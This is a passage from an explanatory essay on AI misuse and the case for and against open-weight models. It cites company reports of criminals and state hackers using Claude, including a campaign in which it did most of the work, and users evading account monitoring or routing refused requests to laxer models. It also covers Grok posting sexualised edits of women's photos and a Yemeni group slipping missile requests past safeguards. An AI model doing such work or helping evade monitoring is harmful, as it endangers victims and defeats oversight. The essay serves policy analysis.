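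Five teams is a small sample, and they were writing plans. The testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some of those errors were large, such as quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or doses that were guesses. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in areas they knew least, but one warned that people may get this impression because they can't see mistakes outside their own field. In the laboratory trial, earlier biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells. But everyone in that trial was close to a beginner, so we can't infer much from this about people with a degree and a year of lab experience.

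Whether AI adds more risk by helping novices or by helping trained people depends on the numbers. Suppose 110 of the 120 people who attempt mass harm each year are novices, each with a one in a million chance of success, and the other ten have laboratory training and a one in 1,000 chance. The trained people then account for about 99% of the expected successes. Making novices five times as likely to succeed would add about 0.0004 successes a year, while making trained people 1.4 times as likely would add 0.004, about nine times as much. But if AI brought every novice up to the level of the trained people, the yearly chance of a success would rise from 1% to 11%, and novices would account for most of that risk.

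So novices matter most if AI can close nearly the whole gap between them and trained people, in this example by making them a thousand times as likely to succeed. Mid-2025 models did not come close to that in the laboratory. Smaller gains for trained people could matter sooner if some of them want to kill, which Amodei doubts. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts now. He expects these trials to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for a known procedure, and the work needs closer supervision.

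## How AI has been misused so far

Trials measure what volunteers can do with AI when researchers set the task, so they don't show how many people would choose to do harm with it. The best evidence on that comes from AI companies, which can see what people ask their closed models to do and sometimes publish what they find.

### Banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. These figures come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January and July 2026 editions of the same page.

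| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The count rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but it doesn't show how much more common malicious users became, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or for using its AI model, Claude, from countries where it doesn't offer the service. It gives no separate figure for each reason and no total number of accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of its users are malicious. Some bans are mistakes. Users made 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals.

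In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. Most involved files that matched known abuse images. Here too, one person can be the subject of many reports.

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people using them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes one account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. It also describes a small group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so anyone who saw just those eight would have counted the group among the harmless majority.

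Some misuse also appears under innocent people's accounts. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign using stolen access keys, the codes that let software use a customer's paid account, so his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners.

Other people move to models that nobody monitors. One reseller took biology requests that Claude would have refused and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. A defence researcher in China ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. Published ban counts also leave out everything people ask open-weight models on their own computers, and stricter policing of closed models could push more misuse onto those models.

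*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This supports the view that well-meaning users outnumber bad ones, but if the ratio is at most three to one, at least a quarter of these scam-related uses are by scammers. A scammer can also send one AI-written message to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves.

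### Computer crime with less skill and fewer people

In some cases AI has clearly supplied skills that the criminal lacked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200 a copy. The seller apparently could not write or repair its main parts without Claude. The same report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, earning money for their government. Such workers used to need years of training, but some of those who used Claude could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English on their own.

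In early 2026 an attacker with low to medium skill got into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the entrance to an organisation's network, in over 55 countries. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, investigated the attack in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) and believes the attacker was one Russian-speaking person or a very small group seeking money. The attacker used commercial AI services to write the attack plans and so many software tools that AWS would normally have suspected a well-funded team. The attacker stole complete sets of login details from several organisations and targeted their backups, which looked like preparation for ransomware.

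The attacker succeeded where owners had neglected basic precautions, and mostly failed elsewhere. When a plan from the AI didn't fit what he found, he could not adapt it and moved on to an easier victim. AWS knows this because he left his plans and stolen data unprotected on a server. More careful criminals are harder to study, so the published cases may make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are.

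The French-speaking hacker with the stolen keys did more damage. In spring 2026 he targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. He took party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Working alone, according to Anthropic, he then used Claude to help build a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

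AI also lets criminal groups and governments do more with the people they have. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a skilled criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to steal and how much money to demand, which was sometimes over $500,000. Anthropic's 2026 report describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

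Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known government case. The attackers, whom Anthropic confidently identifies as a Chinese state-sponsored group, tried to break into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded with a few. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. A government like China's already employs skilled hackers, so here AI mainly saved labour.

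By 2026 attackers were also using AI to find new weaknesses in software. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes what Google believes is the first case of an attacker using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. Google says attackers' use of AI is moving from early experiments to an industrial scale.

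OpenAI's reports are less dramatic. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found criminals adding AI to their existing methods, such as a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to be more efficient and make fewer errors. The 2026 report of the same name likewise found that people typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that none of the hacking operations in its own 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and that in several of the most serious ones a person directed every step.

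The two companies' accounts are consistent if AI has mostly made attacks cheaper. Suppose a thief would make $500 on average from attacking a small firm. The attack isn't worth doing if it takes $2,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time, but if AI cuts the cost to $50, it becomes profitable, as do attacks on thousands of similar firms. Crime can then rise steeply without people becoming less honest or using new methods.

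*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest collection of cases, gives some idea of what most AI-assisted attackers do. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 (summarised in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). Attackers used Claude to write malicious software on 67.3% of the accounts, but on only 6.5% did they use it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is harder. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a wide range of methods no longer identifies an expert.

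Anthropic rated 33% of these attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score also adds points for harm that might have happened, so it does not measure damage done. They chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail about them, so the percentages may not hold for all malicious hackers, let alone those using other companies' models.

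### Trials of novice hackers

The criminal cases suggest that AI helps beginners a lot, but the first large trial found little sign of this. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. They were meant to represent attackers below expert level, and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. People generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Chance could explain the difference in results between those who had AI and those who didn't.

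That result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. They concluded that AI from April 2026 makes hacking abilities much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. A novice can now hand much of the job to the AI, as with the computer tasks in the biology trials.

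AI agents still have limits. *Beyond Automation*, a November 2026 study of security testing, gave 40 people eight hours to attack a test network, some with AI and some without. In the same study, an AI agent working alone failed to get into any of the network's internal computers.

Experts may gain more from AI than beginners, at least in contests. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and weak teams may have turned to it because they were weak.

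Contests also probably understate the danger from beginners, because contestants have to solve the problems they are given, while a criminal can look for the easiest victim. Suppose a beginner with AI can break into one organisation in 100. If a trial gave him ten typical organisations to attack, he would fail at all of them about 90% of the time, and the trial would show almost no uplift. But if his AI tried 10,000 organisations, it would get into about 100. The attacker in the AWS case reached 600 firewalls in roughly this way, without much hacking skill.

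Someone trying to make a biological weapon has much less to gain from this. Making the weapon is the hard part, and it stays hard however many potential victims there are. The spread of AI-assisted hacking is therefore weaker evidence about bioterrorism than it may seem.

### Propaganda, missiles and virus research

LeCun gave propaganda as an example of a harm that good people's AI would stop. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operation that is a partial test of that idea. A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, and ran more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. The agency took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Almost no real people seem to have responded.

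This result supports LeCun's view but not his reason for it, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that readers' AI assistants filtered out the articles. AI made the articles easy to produce, but the sites had no audience. The operations that reached many people already had a state-run or state-backed broadcaster, such as a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set up in the Central African Republic.

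AI can likewise supply some of what weapons work needs, but not all of it. A group in northern Yemen that already had hardware used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, since within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had a working weapon. It banned them, but they had already built simulation tools they could use without Claude.

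Anthropic also published five cases from biology. The users were working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects, and didn't much resemble Amodei's disturbed loner. Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. One was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had provided mostly clerical help. In another case, a reseller's customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

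Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases do not show an imminent biological threat. But even after reading the conversations, investigating the accounts and consulting its own biologists, Anthropic could not tell whether some of the work was for vaccines or weapons, so it cannot reliably count malicious users.

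### Sexual images made with Grok

The clearest evidence about ordinary people comes from a harm that took no skill. Around the start of January 2026, many users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. From these it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Neither figure shows how many of the images depicted real people without their consent. After a public outcry, X limited the tool to paying customers and then said it would block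 edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

Software for making fake nude pictures had existed for years, but people had to seek out the websites that offered it. Grok put a similar tool in an app they already had open. Many users made their requests in public, sometimes directly under the woman's own post, so they can't have been very afraid of punishment or embarrassment. Some probably thought of it as a joke.

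Most people could still be good. If each user made ten images, a figure chosen only for illustration, then 300,000 people would have made the 3 million images. That is a small fraction of 1% of X's users, but 2,500 times the 120 would-be mass killers in the earlier example. The share of people who will do harm depends heavily on the harm, and it grows when the act takes one sentence, costs nothing and seems to have no consequences.

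Few of these people would help to start a pandemic, so the episode provides almost no evidence about how many would. But it is evidence against the idea that bad users are a fixed group who can't be deterred and can safely be told apart from everyone else. It also supports Mowshowitz's view that a little inconvenience prevents a lot of misuse, because Grok mainly removed inconvenience.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

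A few people have consulted chatbots before violent attacks. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself before it exploded. The explosion left seven people with minor injuries and did little damage beyond the vehicle. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The soldier served in the Army's Special Forces, so he already had experience with weapons.

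In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He believed that people should not be brought into existence without their consent and wanted an end to human life, which makes his case unusually relevant to Torres's question about who would destroy the world. Investigators also said that an associate, who shared his views, had shipped him a large quantity of a chemical for making explosives. The chatbot may have shortened his research, but he still needed to obtain materials.

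The deadliest of these cases involved guns. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold. OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second account. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT gave the attacker any ability to kill beyond what the guns provided.

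It is not clear that AI made any of the three attacks possible. The Justice Department established in the 1990s that bomb instructions were easy to find, and firing a gun doesn't require a chatbot. A chatbot might instead affect whether someone decides to attack, by encouraging a grievance or by talking them out of violence. Chat logs can show what an attacker asked but not what he would have done without the answers.

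In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the future killer, out of hundreds of millions of users, about eight months before the attack. OpenAI banned the account, but to prevent the attack, somebody would have had to recognise that this user was more dangerous than the many others who write about violence and never act on it.

### Common harms and a missing catastrophe

People now commonly use AI to commit fraud, write malicious software, steal data and make sexual images. Each incident usually does limited harm, but there are so many that the total is large. AI has rarely, if ever, made a real difference in a killing. From the public record, no individual or group appears to have killed large numbers of people in an attack they could not have carried out without AI.

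How reassuring this is depends on what one feared. In July 2025, about 1.4 years ago, OpenAI first treated a model as possibly able to help novices cause severe biological harm. The table shows the chance of getting through 1.4 years without a catastrophe for three of the yearly risks in the earlier example.

| Yearly chance of at least one success | Chance of none in 1.4 years |
|---|---|
| 70% | 19% |
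| 11% | 85% |
| 1.2% | 98% |

The quiet period is fairly good evidence against a yearly risk of 70%, because it would be about five times less likely at that risk than at 1.2%. It barely helps distinguish a risk of 11% from one of 1.2%. Even these comparisons overstate the strength of the evidence, because a biological attack might take a year or more to prepare, and someone who began with the help of a 2025 model might not have finished.

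Criminals were using AI agents for extortion within months of the first good ones becoming available, and by 2026 thieves, spies and political hackers were all using them. Many people want money, and AI can largely do the hacking for them. If people who wanted mass death were nearly as common, and AI helped them nearly as much, some failed biological plots should probably have come to light by now. None have, which is some evidence that the motive is rare, that the hands-on work is still hard, or both.

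But people have mostly had access to the strongest models only with safeguards. Anthropic found hackers misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none misusing Fable or Mythos, which are more capable and have tighter controls. The bird flu researcher could use only weak models. So the record is mainly evidence of what happens when companies monitor their users and refuse some requests, and much weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone could download the strongest models and run them unsupervised.

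## Whether well-meaning users can protect everyone else

A developer can no longer monitor a model's users after publishing its weights. Howard expects a well-meaning majority of those users to find and block attacks instead, using the same AI.

### Three arguments for relying on defence

Howard takes computer security as his model, where outsiders have long found flaws that a program's owner missed. He would feel safer if the world's leading academics in cybersecurity and bioweapons had full access to study AI and shared all their work than if a handful of people at one company had that access. He also expects AI to help find the laboratories and machines that need protection, since "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it".

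After someone finds a weakness, somebody still has to fix it. The comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because users of a shared program want its flaws repaired and install the fixes that volunteers write. If researchers find a way around an open-weight model's safeguards, the developer can publish a better version, but a malicious user will keep the old one.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, relies more on powerful institutions than on volunteers to protect everyone else. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argues that if everyone has similar models, governments and companies with more computing power will be able to check bad actors who have less. On its social networks, he says, Meta already uses large AI systems to catch people using smaller ones. He doubts that closing models would keep them from hostile states, which are good at stealing secrets and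 could fit a model on a thumb drive. He expects closed models mainly to deprive small companies and universities.

More computing power helps defenders when both sides use software, as with spam and fake accounts, but it helps much less when defenders need vaccine doses and hospital beds. Zuckerberg treated biology as a possible exception in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought it made sense to worry about bioweapons, suggested keeping some knowledge out of a model's training, and accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if no other AI could counter them. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) turned this into a policy of holding back any model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic biological or chemical attack, until Meta had reduced the risk.

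The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want most protection against AI misuse to sit downstream of the model, in places an attack has to pass through, such as email filters and web browsers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on the context. A persuasive email, for example, may be advertising or the start of a fraud. For catastrophic risks they favour resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. They also expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity.

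Slow adoption of AI may hurt defenders more than attackers. A hospital has to train staff, satisfy regulators and find money before it changes how it works, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. The strength of the argument about context also depends on the request. Millions of people have good reasons to want a persuasive email, but very few need complete instructions for making a dangerous virus, so refusing to provide them does the public little harm.

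### What decides the offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe find that in several kinds of conflict, increasing both sides' resources helps attackers at first and defenders later. If two armies face each other across a long border, a modest increase in the size of both may let the attacker push through a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides makes an invasion harder.

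A simplified version of their argument about software shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently, each side has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and defenders fix all the ones they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they alone have found, and the expected number of these is

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Flaws only attackers know | Chance of at least one |
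|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If AI raised both sides from 10% to 50%, attackers would have nearly three times as many flaws to use. If it then raised both to 99%, attackers would have about one flaw to use. So if AI makes attacks more common for a while, that does not prove it will favour attackers in the long run. The advantage could move from one side to the other even if both got equally good tools.

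A company that can survive an occasional break-in benefits greatly when the number of usable flaws falls from 25 to one. The last column matters when a single break-in would be a catastrophe. In this example, even defenders who find 99% of the flaws face a 63% chance of disaster.

The independence assumption may be wrong in a way that helps defenders. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so whoever searches first has a large advantage. But the calculation also assumes that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. Somebody has to write the fix, and every owner of a vulnerable system has to install it. The more systems there are, the more likely some owners will be late.

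Somebody also has to pay for protection, and it is often not the person who would suffer most from an attack. Thousands of companies may depend on the same free program while each hopes that another will pay to maintain it. An owner who neglects an old server may lose little when criminals use it to attack other people.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, tested many of these conditions at once. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on somebody else's server in some circumstances.

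In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. A developer fixing one of the reported problems noticed signs of another, but nobody knew how an attacker could use it. Each possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking software built on PHP, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the resulting delay as "a structural failure".

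On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began another audit, under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that attackers could use the old problem to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, which fits the idea that people searching with similar tools find the same flaws. The company Wiz reported another way to attack within two weeks. The foundation then made the repair its top priority and privately gave the fix to large web hosts and software distributors, so that they could protect their customers as soon as it became public.

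The secret held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when rumours spread online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Early the next day the software distributor Chainguard released the fix before everyone else, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. The foundation published the fix on 21 October, a day early, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they dealt with the problem.

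Some attackers started before the fix was public. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports attempts from 1,187 internet addresses by 25 October, but no mass exploitation and no public attack program that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. CrowdSec, which sells software that filters web traffic, had begun blocking the attack nearly four hours before PHP released its fix. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of downstream defence, and it protected owners who had not yet updated.

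A few attacks did succeed. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) describes break-ins on 24 October at decoy servers, which a researcher had configured in a way that made the attack easier. A security company also claimed that a separate chain of attacks had taken over 25 servers. Early reports were not always reliable. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) carries a correction from Palo Alto Networks, which had linked a break-in at a European government agency to these flaws and later said it could not confirm the link.

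Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that confidential cooperation largely prevented a wave of mass hacking, but also that "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to use. More than a month later, people still disagreed about how serious the danger had been. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks cannot settle this, since either a small danger or successful hurried repairs could explain it.

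The case gives the optimists solid support on one point, because well-meaning people using AI understood the flaws before most criminals did. But they did not need everyone to have the strongest models. The PHP Foundation's tools included Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is not open to everyone. A few defenders with privileged access found the problem, while most attackers had only weaker tools.

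The fix took much longer than the discovery. It came out ten weeks after Calif's report, even though people worked around the clock towards the end. AI also made more work for the security team, which had published 15 flaws since July and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation notes that a person still works on every patch. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) explains that the team is a small group of volunteers and contractors, and asks for money from the businesses that rely on PHP.

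Copying a patch costs almost nothing, but many owners never install one. Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get the fix. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions that the PHP project no longer repairs. The first patch was also incomplete. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (2026) described another flaw that made the old line of attack possible again.

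### Why a pandemic is harder to patch

An unpatched website is mostly a problem for its owner and users, but a person with an infectious disease can pass it to people who took every precaution. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in the ten weeks between the report of the PHP flaw and its fix.

Testing and manufacturing COVID-19 vaccines took much longer than designing them. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and the drug company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first widely tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused at least 3 million deaths in 2020. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

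Still, COVID-19 vaccines prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths in their first year (Watson et al., 2022, *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*). A few teams of scientists produced that benefit, which is a strong argument for giving good researchers good tools.

AI will probably speed up vaccine design more than the rest of vaccine development, but design was already fast in 2020. Researchers must still test whether a vaccine is safe in people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in science generally, societies will not and should not allow researchers to experiment on people as fast as a computer can suggest experiments. Their argument is reassuring about how quickly AI will change society, but it also explains why defence against a new disease may stay slow.

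Some defences work before anyone has identified the germ. Masks, better ventilation and air filters block many airborne diseases, and testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early. None of them requires the defender to have better AI than the attacker. But however well-meaning most people are, someone has to pay for these defences and install them in advance, and a government that spends heavily on protection against a rare disaster may have nothing visible to show voters for decades.

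### Buying time for defenders

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues that restrictions on AI can give defenders time but can't keep a capability scarce forever. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she observes that the first model with a new capability is usually very expensive to build, so only a few companies have the capability at first. Costs then fall, and other developers catch up. She calls the time between the first model and wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare for a world in which everyone has the capability.

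Her idea answers part of Howard's objection that people will get hold of powerful models anyway. A restriction that delays this by a year can still be worth having if defenders can do something useful in that time. It is worth much less if they do nothing or if the work takes ten years. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. That may be enough time to fix a program but not to re-equip the world's hospitals.

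On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to create such a buffer. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish adopting those standards themselves in the first half of 2027. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

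The companies could withhold the methods because they control the models. If a developer had published a model's weights before anyone noticed what it could do, any user could have asked it to look for the same weaknesses. Keeping the methods secret also does the public little harm, since very few people need to know how to break encryption they are about to replace.

It is unclear how long the buffer will last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third with a similar model may well do the same, and the announcement revealed that there is something to find. Replacing cryptography is also slow, because it is built into bank systems, phones, cars and factory equipment. In 2022 the White House set 2035 as its target for moving federal systems to quantum-resistant cryptography. If the weaknesses affect encrypted messages, a spy who has already copied some could read them later, and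 no update would protect those copies. Outsiders can't tell whether this applies until the companies name the algorithms.

### Checking orders for DNA

Some restrictions apply to materials instead of AI. Companies that sell custom DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. This works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. It also inconveniences far fewer people than limiting AI models would, which is why Howard preferred to secure DNA printers.

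The law on screening synthetic DNA orders has many gaps. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every American supplier to screen its orders, though many did voluntarily. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to require it. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025.

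Voluntary screening is only as effective as the least careful supplier. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screened carefully, a determined customer would only need to find the other one. A law that covers every supplier in one country doesn't bind suppliers abroad, and laboratories that own machines for making DNA don't have to place an order at all.

Screening software can also fall behind AI. In a 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxins so that some screening programs missed them. The team warned the companies before publishing, and most of the programs improved after updates, though they still missed about 3% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. The fix could spread easily because only a few companies had to install it. Screening that misses 3% is useful against an amateur who makes one attempt, but much less useful against someone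 who can keep trying without attracting attention.

Order screening would not stop a scientist who already has access to a dangerous organism at work, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins did. Screening mainly hinders outsiders, the group that AI might help most.

### The marginal-risk test

Restrictions on AI itself need a stronger justification, because they affect many more people. A common test is an open-weight model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues ask researchers to specify the threat and measure existing risk and defences before estimating the marginal risk and how easily people could defend against it. They found that most studies of misuse left out some of these steps. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used similar reasoning in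 2024 when it recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

The test keeps us from blaming AI for every harm that involves it. If a chatbot repeats bomb instructions that have been in libraries for decades, withholding the chatbot may prevent very little harm.

But the result depends on what each new model is compared with. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 25% over the previous one, and regulators allow any increase below 30%. Every model passes, yet after ten releases the chance of success is more than nine times what it was at the start. Regulators can avoid this by comparing new models with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with the internet in 2022. But they could then block a company from publishing a model barely better than one everyone already has, which would protect almost nobody.

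The first open model to cross a dangerous threshold may therefore add a large risk, while later ones add little because the first is already available. Nobody can recall a released model if the test was wrong. Those are good reasons to require stronger evidence before the first such release than before the tenth, even if the models are nearly identical.

### Who controls the strongest models

Howard's deepest objection to restriction is that it concentrates power. He expects the few with full access to the strongest models to use them to build better ones and pull further ahead. He also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that if we all depend on a handful of models, one flaw could harm everyone.

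In June 2026 the United States showed how much power a government can have over access to AI. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it stated that no licence was required. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

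These events support Howard's worry about unaccountable power. If officials don't publish their criteria, the public can't tell whether they blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased them. Defenders who relied on the withdrawn models also lost them for 19 days. But two companies had to delay or withdraw products, which is far from the collapse of free society that Howard fears. The government could also reverse its decision, because the weights had never been public.

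Some kinds of restriction concentrate power more than others. When Anthropic and OpenAI keep a method for attacking cryptography to themselves, nobody else loses a useful product, but two private companies now know something that could be very valuable to a spy. When a company gives a new model to security teams a few months before the public, it decides which teams get the head start. A permanent ban on strong open-weight models would concentrate much more power, because universities, small companies and most countries would depend on whoever owned the closed ones.

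Giving defenders early access seems the most promising compromise for software, where a few months can be enough to find and fix many flaws. It works only if the right people are included. The volunteers who maintain a widely used program may matter more than a large corporation, but they are less likely to have lawyers or contacts at an AI company. Governments could reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing the rules for access, letting applicants appeal to an independent body, and giving each restriction an end date unless officials can produce evidence for extending it.

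An end date is harder to set for biology. If developers can't openly release a model until vaccines can reach most of the world within weeks, they may wait decades, and researchers in poorer countries would bear much of the harm from the delay. Releasing it sooner would expose everyone to a risk that only a few people chose to take.
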